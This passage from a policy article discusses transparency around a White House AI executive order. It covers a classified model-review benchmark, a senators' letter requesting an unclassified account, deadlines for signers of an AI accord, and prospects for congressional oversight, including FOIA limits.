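The White House could fix most of the problems in its column without declassifying the benchmark. It could publish who may submit a model, what reviewers may do with it, how the government chooses trusted partners and how a developer can object. A classified annex could hold the benchmark, along with the review site's location and security arrangements, which could help a thief. Developers' trade secrets would stay protected, since the order already requires confidentiality and intellectual-property safeguards for submitted models, according to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*.

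In August, senators requested an unclassified account of the administration's policy within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, and called for a public framework set out in law. Senator Gillibrand's office published their letter, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026).

The administration has been more open about another voluntary scheme. On December 3 it published deadlines for the companies that signed its AI accord, including December 31 for hiring an external auditor, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The administration may soon face more pressure over the framework. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and that several of those due to lead committees have promised to investigate technology policy. FOIA's exemptions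 don't let the government withhold information from Congress, so a committee could demand the seven pages whatever the court decides.
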